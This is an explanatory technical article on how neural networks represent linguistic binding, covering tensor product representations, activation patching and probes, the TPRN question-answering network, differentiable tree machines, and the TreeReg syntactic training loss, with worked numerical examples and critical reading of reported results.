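# Changing a model's internal representations to match linguistic structure, and what this reveals about its decisions

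## What binding is, and how a model's representations can be changed

Neural networks represent the text they process as lists of numbers. Linguists describe the same text with categories such as noun, subject and modifier, but ordinary training does not require the numbers to follow those categories. Since the 1980s, some researchers have built or trained networks so that the numbers follow grammar. Others have edited the numbers inside a trained network to test whether its answers depend on grammatical structure. Much of this work concerns *binding*, the link that a text's grammar or meaning sets between items, such as an adjective and its noun.

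### Representations, layers, attention and training

A network's *representation* of a word, a sentence or an image is the list of numbers (the activation vector) that it computes for that item. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then processes them in stages called *layers*, each of which uses the previous layer's vectors to compute a new vector for each token. "Dogs jump." typically yields three vectors at every layer, the last of them for the full stop. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, examined seven language models whose vectors had between 1,600 and 5,376 entries, and a person would learn almost nothing from reading such a list.

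*Attention* is the step that moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes a query vector and a key vector. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more weight the second token gets when the layer updates the first. This is how the vector for "jump" can come to contain information about "dogs". In most language models, a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so the full stop is the first token whose vector can contain information about the whole sentence.

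A *training loss* is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Training lowers the loss by making small adjustments to the network's weights, the multipliers that turn one layer's vectors into the next layer's. Since the usual loss depends only on the output, two networks can have the same loss and still arrange their vectors quite differently.

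### The grammatical categories

*Dependency Parsing*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) textbook on language processing, analyses the sentence "I prefer the morning flight through Denver". Each word has a *part of speech*, or word class. The *subject* of "prefer" is "I" and its *object* is "flight". "Morning" and "Denver" are *modifiers*, words that narrow down which flight the speaker means.

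A *constituent* is a group of words that functions as a unit. "The morning flight through Denver" is one, and it contains the smaller constituent "through Denver". A constituent tree shows how such phrases nest. A *dependency parse* does without phrases and draws a labelled arrow from each *head*, the central word of a pair, to its dependent:

| Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation to the head |
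|---|---|---|---|
| I | pronoun | prefer | subject |
| prefer | verb | none | root of the sentence |
| the | determiner | flight | determiner |
| morning | noun | flight | modifier (compound) |
| flight | noun | prefer | object |
| through | preposition | Denver | case marker |
| Denver | proper noun | flight | modifier |

In a dependency tree, one word is the root, every other word has exactly one head, and a single path leads from the root to each word. Universal Dependencies, an open project that annotates sentences in more than 100 languages, uses 37 types of relation between a word and its head.

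Subject and object are grammatical roles, and they do not always match who does what. In "The dogs were chased by the cats", the subject is "the dogs", though the cats do the chasing. So when a method is meant to make a network's vectors follow "roles", it matters whether those are grammatical roles or roles in the event.

### The binding problem

Much research on the internals of trained networks assumes the Linear Representation Hypothesis, under which a representation is a sum of vectors for separate concepts. McCoy and colleagues point out that if a network represented a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation, because addition ignores order.

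For example, suppose the vector for cats is (1, 0) and the vector for dogs is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, each sentence sums to (1, 1). Adding vectors for the grammatical roles does not help. If subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1), the total is (2, 2) whichever animal does the chasing. We can tell from the sum that cats, dogs, a subject and an object are all present, but not which animal is the subject and which is the object.

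The *binding problem* is the question of how a network that spreads its information over shared units can represent which pieces belong together. The problem also arises outside language. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the example of a red apple beside a green pear. If a network has features for red, green, apple and pear, all four become active, but the same four would be active for a green apple beside a red pear. Frank Rosenblatt, an early builder of neural networks, described a simple form of the problem in 1961.

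Greff and colleagues also made a stronger claim, that the binding problem was the underlying reason networks generalised poorly to new combinations of familiar things. They reasoned that training fixes the weights, which largely determine how information flows, whatever the input. The claim now looks too sweeping for large language models, since McCoy and colleagues found evidence of role-and-filler structure in all seven they studied.

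Binding is also harder in sentences than in a scene with two fruits on a table. The linguist Ray Jackendoff split the binding problem into four challenges, which the survey *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) lists. One is the large number of bindings. Another is repetition, as in "the small cat chased the big cat", where a network must represent two separate cats, each with its own adjective. The other two are attaching values to variables and relating the bindings held briefly in working memory to those in long-term memory.

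One solution is to give every pairing of word and role its own code, so that "cats as subject" and "cats as object" count as unrelated items. This works, but 50,000 words and 20 roles would need a million codes, and nothing learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, an early statement of a better scheme, Smolensky adds that a network with one unit per pairing has a fixed limit on how many positions it can represent.

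### Binding by multiplication

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) set out the better scheme, the tensor product, in full. The work began as a reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that neural networks were inadequate for representing structure.

The method treats a structure as a set of *roles*, the positions in it, and *fillers*, the items that occupy those positions. Every filler has a vector f and every role a vector r. To bind a filler to its role, multiply each entry of f by each entry of r and write the products in a grid, the tensor product f ⊗ r. To represent the whole structure, add up the grids:

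f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Take the same vectors as before. For "cats chase dogs", cats ⊗ subject is the grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and dogs ⊗ object is the grid with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). For "dogs chase cats", dogs ⊗ subject has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and cats ⊗ object has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), which add up to rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The two sentences now have different codes:

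| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| dogs chase cats | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

*Unbinding* recovers a filler. To find the subject, we multiply each row by the subject vector (1, 0), entry by entry, and add the products. The first sentence gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 for the first row and 0×1 + 1×0 = 0 for the second, which is (1, 0), or cats. The second sentence gives (0, 1), or dogs. Using the object vector (0, 1) instead gives the other animal in each case.

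The vectors in this example are so simple that each cell of the grid stands for one pairing. The example is therefore another form of the one-code-per-pairing scheme, which Smolensky shows to be a special case of the tensor product. The tensor product improves on that scheme when the vectors use all their entries. Similar words can then have similar vectors, as can similar roles, and a network can apply what it has learned about one word or role to others like it.

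But overlapping roles can interfere. If the subject role stays at (1, 0) and the object role changes to (0.6, 0.8), "Cats chase dogs" has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by the subject vector then gives (1, 0.6), which is cats with some of dogs mixed in. Smolensky proved that, for role vectors of equal length, the size of this intrusion is the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.6. It disappears when the roles are at right angles. It can also be avoided whenever each role has one filler and the role vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, because each role then has a separate unbinding vector. The subject's unbinding vector here is (1, −0.75), which yields 1 when multiplied with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector, so it returns exactly (1, 0), the vector for cats.

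Two-entry vectors allow only two independent roles, so a third role for the verb would need three-entry vectors. The grids also grow quickly. *Learning to See Analogies* (Blank, 1997) works through "Mary gave the book to John" with the roles giver, receiver and object of transfer, and notes that the resulting grid is much larger than the original vectors. With 1,000 entries per filler and 50 per role, the grid would have 50,000 cells. Later schemes, including Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, address this growth.

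A subtler weakness appears when a network stores two sentences in one grid. The sum of the codes for "birds chase mice" and "cats chase dogs" equals the sum for "birds chase dogs" and "cats chase mice", so the binding problem returns because the total doesn't record which subject goes with which object. Smolensky discusses the same confusion with pairs of letters and shows that a different choice of roles can remove it, such as giving a letter the role "comes before b" instead of "comes first". A tensor product preserves only the distinctions encoded in its roles, which someone has to choose.

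### Other uses of the word "binding"

A modifier and its noun form another kind of pair. "The clever doctor helped the lawyer" and "the doctor helped the clever lawyer" contain the same words and differ only in which noun "clever" modifies. McCoy and colleagues fit this into the role-and-filler scheme by making "adjective of the subject" a role of its own.

A text can link an entity to an attribute by asserting something about the entity, without using a modifier. After reading "Ann lives in Paris and Ben lives in Rome", a network has to connect Ann with Paris to answer a question about her several sentences later. A visual system has the same task when given an image of a red apple and a green pear, because it has to connect each color with the right fruit.

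Linguists also use "binding" to mean the rules on which earlier expression a word such as "himself" or "him" can refer to. Branco (2021), in *Anaphoric Binding*, contrasts "John said that Peter shaved himself" with "John said that Peter shaved him". "Himself" must refer to Peter, because Principle A requires a reflexive of this type to have a nearby antecedent (the expression it refers back to), typically among the words that belong to the same verb. "Him" can refer to John or some other man but not Peter, because Principle B forbids a pronoun from having an antecedent that close. These principles define which pairings the grammar allows but not how a brain or a network stores them, so a network could obey both principles with any number of internal codes.

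### Where to intervene, and for what purpose

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a network's internal state, made to alter its behaviour or to test what that behaviour depends on. Researchers can also shape that state before the network is in use.

A designer can first shape a model's representations through its architecture, the fixed plan of the network's parts. The designer can reserve places for fillers and roles and build in the multiplication between them, as one 2017 question-answering network does. This fixes the form of the representation, but training still determines what the role vectors represent.

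The training loss offers a softer kind of control. In place of the task error alone, the network minimises

task error + λ × structure error,

where the structure error measures how far the representations depart from, say, a dependency parse, and λ sets how much that departure counts. With λ near zero the extra term does next to nothing. With a very large λ the network may match the parse at the expense of the task.

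A researcher can edit a running model by changing vectors partway through a computation, while leaving the weights as they are. In the toy grid, subtracting cats ⊗ subject from the code for "cats chase dogs" and adding dogs ⊗ subject gives rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is the code for "dogs chase dogs". This changes only the subject. The plain sum (1, 1) can't be edited this cleanly because it doesn't mark either animal as the subject.

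An *interchange intervention* replaces part of the network's state on one input with the same part of its state on a second input, so the new values are copied rather than computed. In the toy case, copying the subject column of "dogs chase cats" into "cats chase dogs" would give the same result as before.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, apply this to real language models under its other common name, activation patching. One prompt reads "the actor will see the student", followed by "the student will be seen by the" and a blank. The other has "linguist" in place of "actor". They run the model on both, then copy the vector at one layer and one token from the linguist prompt into the run on the actor prompt. If the model now fills the blank with "linguist", that vector carried the information the answer depended on. Copying worked best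 at the subject word in early layers and at the final token in late layers, so the information had moved along the sentence in between. The two prompts have to differ only in the respect under study, because the copied vector also carries any other differences between them. If copying a vector has no effect, that doesn't show the vector lacks the information, because the model may also hold it elsewhere.

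Researchers change a network's representations for two reasons. The first is to impose a structure, which they hope will improve the network's answers or make it easier to interpret. The second is to test whether the network uses a structure, including one that nobody imposed. A network doesn't necessarily use a structure imposed on it, because it can satisfy a penalty on its representations and still compute its answers from other entries of the same vectors.

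### Probes, post-hoc explanations and faithfulness

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's representations without changing the network. The simplest kind is linear. For each possible answer, it multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. If we write the toy grids as single lists, "cats chase dogs" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and "dogs chase cats" is (0, 1, 1, 0). A probe that uses the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) to score cats and (0, 0, 1, 0) to score dogs then identifies the subject of both sentences correctly. This is unbinding in different notation, an equivalence that Zhang and McCoy derive in general. They also build working probes from tensor product approximations of the models they study.

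An accurate probe shows that a linear classifier can find the information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. A probe might recover grammatical number from a vector even if later layers ignore it, and only an intervention would show whether they do.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's decision produced after training, without changing how the model was built. A common type is input attribution. In an example from the course slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025), a model judges a film review positive, and the method highlights the words that mattered most to that judgement. The opposite approach is built-in interpretability, in which the architecture or training gives parts of the model a stated meaning from the start.

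*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the decision. An explanation can convince a reader without being faithful. Suppose a model answers "cats" when asked who chases the dogs, and an attribution method highlights "cats" in the sentence. A model that always named the first animal in the sentence would produce the same highlight. Testing both models on "Dogs are chased by cats" would distinguish them, because a model that tracks who chases whom still answers "cats" and one that names the first animal answers "dogs". Interventions allow a similar check inside the network. If the model relies on its code for the subject, exchanging that code should change the answer, and exchanging the code that represents an irrelevant modifier should not.

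## A question-answering network built from symbols and roles

Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017), in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, built tensor products into a network that answers questions about a passage. They gave it a set of symbols and roles with no meanings attached and trained it on passages, questions and answers, without any grammatical labels. Then they looked at which symbol and role the network assigned to each word. They expected the symbols to take on word meanings and the roles to take on grammatical categories such as subject or determiner.

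The design is called the Tensor Product Recurrent Network, or TPRN. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and uses its representation of each word to compute its representation of the next. Most language-processing networks worked this way until they were replaced by the Transformer, the attention-based design used in today's language models.

The task was SQuAD, a reading test with more than 100,000 questions on about 500 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of the passage, so a network only has to output the positions where the answer starts and ends. TPRN modifies BiDAF, a strong six-layer system for this test. The first two layers turn characters and words into vectors. The third reads the text in both directions and adjusts each word's vector to its context, and the last three compare the question with the passage and locate the answer. Palangi and colleagues replaced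 only the recurrent units in the third layer, so most of the network is as hard to interpret as before.

### How the network encodes a word

For each word, TPRN computes two lists of weights between 0 and 1. a_S has one weight for each of 100 symbols, and a_R has one for each of 20 roles. Both depend on the word and on the network's code for the previous word, so "who" at the start of a question can get a different symbol from "who" after "Doctor".

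Each symbol and each role also has a learned vector of ten numbers. The symbol vectors are the columns of a matrix S, and the role vectors are the columns of a matrix R. The network adds up the symbol vectors in proportion to their weights, which gives s = S a_S, and does the same for the roles, which gives r = R a_R. It then binds the two results with the tensor product:

v = s rᵀ = S B Rᵀ, where B = a_S a_Rᵀ

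The small ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. B has 100 rows and 20 columns, and each cell measures how strongly one pairing of symbol and role applies to the word. S and R are the same for every word, but B changes. The result, v, is a 10-by-10 grid of numbers, which the network passes to its later layers.

Suppose the network has only two symbols, occupation (1, 2) and place (3, 0), and two roles, subject (1, −1) and object (0, 1). For the word "composer", the weights might be 0.9 for occupation, 0.1 for place, 1 for subject and 0 for object. B then has rows (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0). The symbol vector is 0.9 × (1, 2) + 0.1 × (3, 0) = (1.2, 1.8), the role vector is (1, −1), and v has rows (1.2, −1.2) and (1.8, −1.8).

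In Smolensky's original scheme, the code for a sentence is the sum of the grids for all its words. TPRN instead keeps a separate grid for each word, formed by binding that word's symbol to its role. Palangi and colleagues acknowledge that this uses tensor products only to a modest degree and present the network as a proof of concept.

### The penalty for undecided selections

Nothing in these equations makes the network settle on one symbol. If a word's weight were spread over thirty symbols, nobody could say which symbol the word had. Palangi and colleagues therefore added a quantization penalty to the training loss. For a list of weights a, the penalty is

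Q(a) = Σ aᵢ²(1 − aᵢ)² + (Σ aᵢ² − 1)²

and the network pays it once for the symbol weights and once for the role weights. Some lists of three weights show what each term does:

| Weights | First term | Second term | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first term is zero only if every weight is exactly 0 or 1, so it discourages partial selections. On its own, it would allow two full selections, or none. The second term rules those out because it is zero only if the squared weights add up to 1. Both terms are zero only when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

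This penalty is a structure error of the kind described in the previous section, with a λ of 0.00001, though Palangi and colleagues found that their results did not depend much on that value. The penalty includes no rules of grammar, so a network that put "the" in a different role every time would incur no penalty as long as each selection was clear-cut. Any match between roles and grammar therefore has to come from the texts and the task. The penalty also applies only during training, and the finished network can still produce a blend.

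### Accuracy

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a human's, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Palangi and colleagues ran the published BiDAF code themselves for the comparison:

| Score | TPRN | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, development data | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Exact match, test data | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| F1, development data | 74.4 | 73.5 |
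| F1, test data | 76.3 | 76.8 |

TPRN scored about a point higher on the development data and half a point lower on the test data, so the two systems roughly tied. Neither had the top score even in 2017, and language models have long since surpassed both.

Palangi and colleagues conclude from these scores that a network can be made interpretable without performing worse. The scores support this less directly than they appear to, because they come from a larger network than the one the researchers interpreted. The larger network had 600 symbols and 100 roles rather than 100 symbols and 20 roles, and it also had a gating mechanism copied from the units that TPRN replaced. The table does show that a layer built from tensor products can match an ordinary one. It doesn't show how well the smaller network answered questions, or whether anyone could have made sense of 600 symbols.

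### What the roles came to mean

To interpret a role, Palangi and colleagues listed the question words whose weight on it exceeded a threshold set separately for each role. Role 9 was the clearest case. Its list included 76% of the occurrences of "the", 52% of "an", 46% of "a" and 36% of "its", along with a few of "of" and "Century". A word that strongly activated role 9 was a determiner with probability 0.96, while "a", "an" and "the" activated the role with probability 0.70.

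That gap was far wider for role 17, which they interpret as the role for predicates (verbs and adjectives). Of the words in role 17, 82% were verbs or adjectives, but only 4% of verbs were in role 17. So being in role 17 is a fairly good sign that a word is a predicate, but it doesn't show which roles the network assigned to the other 96% of verbs.

Role 10 separated plurals from singulars. Its weight was above 0.25 for every occurrence of "areas" and below 0.25 for every occurrence of "area". It averaged 0.1 for each of the pronouns "he" and "him". Palangi and colleagues also linked role 6 to grammatical subjects, and role 1 to the phrase in a question that specifies what the asker wants to know, such as "what type of TV show".

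This collection mixes different kinds of category. A determiner is a word class, plural is a feature that a word has in addition to its class, and subject is a function within a sentence. A linguist would put these on separate levels, since a single word can be a noun, a plural and a subject at once, but in TPRN they compete for weight in one list of 20. The network learned grammatical distinctions that nobody had labelled for it, but it did not learn a grammar like the one in a textbook.

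The standard Stanford tagger, a program that labels each word with its part of speech, had trouble with the name *Doctor Who* in questions about the television series. In one count of 185 cases, the tagger made 46 errors (about 25%), while TPRN's roles made 7 (about 4%).

The word "Who" occurred 167 times as part of the name "Doctor Who", and the tagger labeled it a question word every time. TPRN kept it out of role 1, the question-phrase role, in 81% of cases. In "Who is the producer of Doctor Who?", for example, it assigned role 1 only to the first "Who". Its mistakes were all in questions where a real question word came earlier. TPRN also correctly handled all 30 real uses of "who" as a question word in sentences that mentioned the series. The tagger mislabeled "Doctor" as a verb in four of the five places where "to" came before "Doctor Who", and TPRN avoided this error all five times.

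These comparisons are fair evidence that the roles depend on context, because a network that only looked up each word would have treated both instances of "Who" alike. But they are weak evidence that TPRN is a better tagger in general, because all the cases involve one name and a person had to decide what each role meant before anyone could count errors.

### What the symbols came to mean

Palangi and colleagues assigned each of the 120,950 words in the validation data to the symbol whose vector was most similar to the word's own. They then judged "by inspection" whether the words closest to each symbol belonged together. Symbol 11 included most forms of the verb "to be", with 93.2% of the occurrences of "is" and 85.8% of "was". Symbol 27 included "printmaker", "composer", "mathematician" and "guitarist", so they labelled it "occupation". Symbol 6 included "Brisbane", "Scotland" and "Cyprus",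 and they labelled it "geopolitical unit".

Further down the lists, the words fit their labels less well. The network also assigned the occupation symbol to "how" and "strict", and the geopolitical one to "flexibility" and "freedom". Symbol 29 is labeled "month of the year", and the network assigned it to at least some occurrences of ten of the twelve month names. But it did so for only 29% of the occurrences of "January" and none of "May" or "September". The word closest to the symbol was "1862", and the nearest words were mostly years but also included "kilometre", "slavery" and "Rhine".

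Some symbols had no meaning that Palangi and colleagues could identify. Their example is symbol 2, whose closest words include "phrase", "mean", "call", "nickname", "spelled", "name" and "defines", along with "God" and "happened". Another reader might well call this the symbol for names and definitions, and it seems no less coherent than the month symbol. Such judgments depend heavily on who inspects the lists. A stricter test would have had several people label the lists independently, or pick out a word inserted from another symbol's list.

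### From a wrong symbol to a wrong answer

The network gave the word "who" different symbols depending on its use. It assigned symbol 52 to all 1,062 uses of "Who" as the main question word at the start of a question. When "Who" was part of the series' name, the network correctly assigned symbol 98 in 126 cases and wrongly assigned symbol 52 in 27. About half of those 27 also had role 1, the question-phrase role, compared with only one of the 126. Errors in symbol and role therefore tended to occur together, as we would expect if both came from treating the name as a question word.

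One of the misread questions was "What type/genre of TV show is Doctor Who?" The network gave "Who" the question-word symbol and answered "Time Lord", the Doctor's fictional species. That would be a sensible answer to a question beginning with "who", but it is not a genre. Palangi and colleagues concluded that the wrong symbol had led to the wrong answer, and they believed this was the first time anyone had traced a network's output error to a specific error in its internal representation.

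Two rates support the example. When "Who" had the wrong symbol, 4 of the 9 errors (44%) were of this type, and the rate was 9% when it had the correct name symbol. One fewer error of this type among the nine would have made the first rate 33%, and one more would have made it 56%. The 9% is reported without counts, and the smallest that would give it are 1 in 11. If those were the counts, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in eight.

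It is also unclear what the rates measure. The 9 includes only errors, so it leaves out the questions that the network got right despite the wrong symbol. Four such errors out of all 27 misread names would be 15%. The passage that gives the rates also refers to symbol 25, which stands for "who" in phrases like "the actor who", but the example and the other counts suggest that 52 was meant.

More data would establish the size of the difference, but not whether the symbol caused the answer, because an unusual question could independently lead to a wrong symbol and a wrong answer. One could test this by running the network on the *Doctor Who* question, replacing symbol 52 with symbol 98 for that one word, changing nothing else, and checking whether the answer changed to a genre. The network reads in both directions, so one would have to make the replacement in both. TPRN is unusually well suited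 to this test because each selection is an explicit list of weights. Palangi and colleagues did not edit symbols or roles in this way, but McCoy and colleagues later edited roles in an ordinary language model.

The selections must affect the answer, because the later layers receive the text only through the grids that this layer produces. It is uncertain whether the labels describe the part of the grids that affects the answer. The symbol vector for "engineer" has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the occupation symbol. By Pythagoras, a component about 0.63 times as long as the whole vector points in some other direction, and the later layers receive that too. That component may well be necessary, because the network has to distinguish an engineer from a chemist to answer questions about either. Role 10 has a similar problem. A weight of 0.25, well short of a full selection, separates singular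 from plural, so some of the grammatical information is in the small weights that the penalty was meant to remove.

### Later networks with built-in tensor products

McCoy and colleagues list eight papers from 2018 to 2024, including the published version of this one, that build tensor products or related structures into networks. The usual aim was to help networks handle new combinations of familiar parts.

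One of the eight carried the learned roles over to the Transformer. In *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) gave every layer 50 roles to select from and used attention's output as the filler. To save space, they multiplied only the matching entries of the role and filler vectors, which gives the diagonal of the full grid, and then added the filler back in. The model scored higher than a Transformer with the same number of layers and vector size on three of four summarization datasets, and about the same on the fourth. The gains were modest. On BBC news articles, a score for word overlap with the human-written summary rose from 34.46 to 35.84.

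The selections were much cleaner than one might expect from TPRN, with a top weight above 0.98 in over 90% of the lists of role weights. Probes also found grammatical information in the roles. At the last layer, a probe predicted the next word's part of speech from the role vectors with an F1 score of 56.0. But the same kind of probe scored 73.9 on the filler vectors, which were supposed to hold the meaning, so the split between grammar and meaning was partial at best. Each layer also adds the filler back in without binding it to its role, so later layers can use the filler alone.

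*Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023) went further and built in the operations as well as the encoding. Its Differentiable Tree Machine stores a sentence as a tree in which each position is a role and the word or label at that position is the filler. The machine can take a tree's left branch, take its right branch, or join two trees under a new root, and each operation is a fixed matrix calculation. At every step, a Transformer layer weights the three operations and the trees in memory. The last tree the machine produces is the output.

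Soulos and colleagues trained the network on tasks such as converting the tree of an active or passive sentence into a logical form, then tested it on adjectives it had never seen and on longer structures. It scored 100% on three of the four tasks and 93% to 94% on the other. On those three, the ordinary networks mostly scored 0%, and none got above 19%. When the researchers let training find the tree operations instead of fixing them in advance, accuracy on new structures fell from 100% to 35%, while accuracy on new words stayed at 99%. Most of the accuracy on new structures therefore depended on the fixed operations, and a tree-shaped code alone was not enough.

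By the end of training the weights had become nearly all-or-nothing, so a person can follow the network's computation step by step, like a program. One such program took 28 steps to turn a logical form into a passive sentence, which meant adding the words "was" and "by". None of the three operations seems able to add a word by itself, but the trace showed how the network combined them to do it. It made an empty tree by taking the right branch of a tree that had only one child, then joined empty trees under the new word.

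This is a stronger explanation than a label on a TPRN symbol, because those operations alone produce the output tree. The trace still doesn't explain why the Transformer layer selected each step. The machine also needs trees as both input and output, and its codes grow exponentially with tree depth.

In *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024) dealt with the memory problem by storing only the filled positions, each with a numerical address. The root's address is 1 and its left child's is 2, or 10 in binary. To take the left branch, the model drops the last binary digit of every address in that branch, which moves the left child to the root. They also extended the method to plain sequences of words. The new version still failed to generalise on some tasks. They trained it from scratch on each dataset, so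 the results don't show how it would compare with a large pretrained language model.

*Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) allows image representations that only approximate a tensor product, so unbinding them returns approximate fillers.

The most recent design, from *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026), puts binding and unbinding inside attention itself. A query can select the yellow object, read off its shape and bind that shape to a new role. The researchers tested the design on copying a feature from one object to another, with some combinations, such as red squares, held out of training. On the red squares, one such layer had a lower error than one layer of ordinary attention in every test, including the harder ones in which two features interact. The experiment involved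 no language, and the researchers supplied the features by hand. They caution that the advantage might disappear once several layers are stacked.

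## Training hidden states and attention to follow parse trees

Soulos and colleagues fixed the tree operations in their network before training began. A looser method keeps the ordinary Transformer and adds a term to its training loss that pushes some of its vectors or attention weights to match a parse of each sentence. Researchers hope this will help the model generalise to constructions and texts unlike those in training, and make its decisions easier to explain, but evidence for one benefit is not evidence for the other.

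### How TreeReg turns brackets into a loss

*Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2025) introduced a loss called TreeReg. It needs a constituent tree for each sentence, which an automatic parser can supply. Every phrase in the tree must split into exactly two parts, as in [dogs [chase [small cats]]].

A Transformer layer runs several copies of attention in parallel, called *attention heads* (unrelated to the head of a phrase), each with its own query and key weights. TreeReg acts on the vectors that a few chosen attention heads produce at one layer. Here h(j) denotes the vector at word j.

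The loss starts from the part of one vector that another vector doesn't account for. If y has length 1, that part of x is

orth(x, y) = x − (x·y) y,

where x·y means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The remainder is at right angles to y. When x also has length 1, the remainder has length 0 if the two vectors lie on the same line and length 1 if they are at right angles.

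Next comes a score for how far a stretch of words, from word i to word j, stands apart from its surroundings:

SCIN(i, j) = ‖orth(h(j), h(i−1))‖ + ‖orth(h(j+1), h(j))‖

The double bars stand for length. The first term compares the vector at the last word of the stretch with the vector just before the stretch began. The second compares the vector at the following word with the vector at the last word. Both terms use the vector at the last word, h(j), because it is the first that can contain information about the whole stretch.

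A span from word i to word j can split after any word q except the last, and each possible split gets the score SCIN(i, q) + SCIN(q+1, j). This score is the sum of four lengths. One compares h(j+1) with h(j) and is the same for every q, so it doesn't affect the choice of split. The others compare h(q) with h(i−1), h(q+1) with h(q), and h(j) with h(q). TreeReg converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and the loss for the span is the negative log probability of the parser's split. TreeReg then repeats the calculation within each of the two parts and adds up the losses.

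For the example, place a start marker before the sentence as word 0. Suppose the start marker and "chase" both have the vector (1, 0, 0), "dogs" has (0, 1, 0), and "small" and "cats" both have (0, 0, 1). Every remainder is then 0 or 1:

| Stretch | Split | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs chase small cats | after "dogs" (parser's choice) | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0.665 |
| dogs chase small cats | after "chase" | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.245 |
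| dogs chase small cats | after "small" | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0.090 |
| chase small cats | after "chase" (parser's choice) | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0.881 |
| chase small cats | after "small" | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0.119 |

The two losses, 0.408 and 0.127, add up to 0.535 for the sentence. "Small cats" adds no loss because a two-word phrase can be split in only one place. If the parser had bracketed the sentence as [[dogs chase] [small cats]], the same vectors would have given a loss of 1.408, and training would have pushed them towards that tree instead.

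TreeReg's loss contains no labels such as noun or subject. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" have the same brackets, so TreeReg can teach a model where phrases begin and end but not which animal chases which.

In their main experiment, Nandi and colleagues applied TreeReg to two of the eight attention heads at layer 12 of a 16-layer model (128 of the layer's 512 dimensions). They applied it once every ten training steps. This setting gave the best results of those they tried. At this frequency, the extra loss lengthened training by about 25%, not counting the time spent parsing. The finished model runs without a parser.

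### What TreeReg did for generalisation

The effect is clearest in an artificial task where the model has to turn sentences like "my raven that doesn't sleep does change" into questions. The correct question begins with "does", but a model that moved the first auxiliary verb would begin with "doesn't". Averaged over four training runs, ordinary four-layer models got the first word right 42.1% of the time, and models with TreeReg got it right 99.6% of the time.

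For ordinary English, Nandi and colleagues used two grammar tests. BLiMP consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and a model scores when it gives the acceptable one the higher probability. SyntaxGym compares probabilities at particular words, such as "is" and "are" after "The author next to the senators". They also measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is undecided, so lower is better. In each cell below, the first number is for the ordinary model and the second for the model with TreeReg:

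| Training text | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | Perplexity, same source | Perplexity, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 71.9, 80.0 | 72.2, 74.8 | 21.6, 22.3 | 49.1, 44.6 |
| Wikipedia | 69.4, 73.7 | 71.0, 72.5 | 17.5, 17.8 | 331.5, 411.1 |
| Wikipedia and some news | 67.2, 76.7 | 71.5, 74.1 | 18.3, 19.7 | 53.2, 50.8 |
| News, starting from a trained model | 83.9, 85.5 | 80.7, 81.9 | 9.24, 9.41 | 15.2, 14.3 |

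The headline gain of 9.5 points on SyntaxGym comes from the third row. Part of it is due to a weaker baseline, because adding news lowered the ordinary model's score from 69.4 to 67.2. Compared with the higher score, the gain is 7.3 points.

The claim of up to 10% lower perplexity on unfamiliar text is based on the first row, where the drop is 9.2%. "Unfamiliar" overstates the difference, since the news collection and the standard Penn Treebank test set both consist of *Wall Street Journal* articles. TreeReg slightly raised perplexity on text from the training source in every row. In the second row, where the parsed sentences came from news that the model was never trained to predict, perplexity on the treebank rose 24%.

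The evidence for a saving in data looks stronger. With TreeReg, a model trained on half the news text scored 4.4 points higher on SyntaxGym than the ordinary model trained on all of it. Parses for 1% of the text were enough for some improvement.

To test whether the trees had to be correct, Nandi and colleagues trained one model on random brackets. It scored 71.8 on SyntaxGym, no better than the ordinary model, and 73.4 on BLiMP, about halfway between the ordinary model and the one trained on real parses. So the SyntaxGym gain depended on real syntax, but some of the BLiMP gain may have come from simply adding a constraint.

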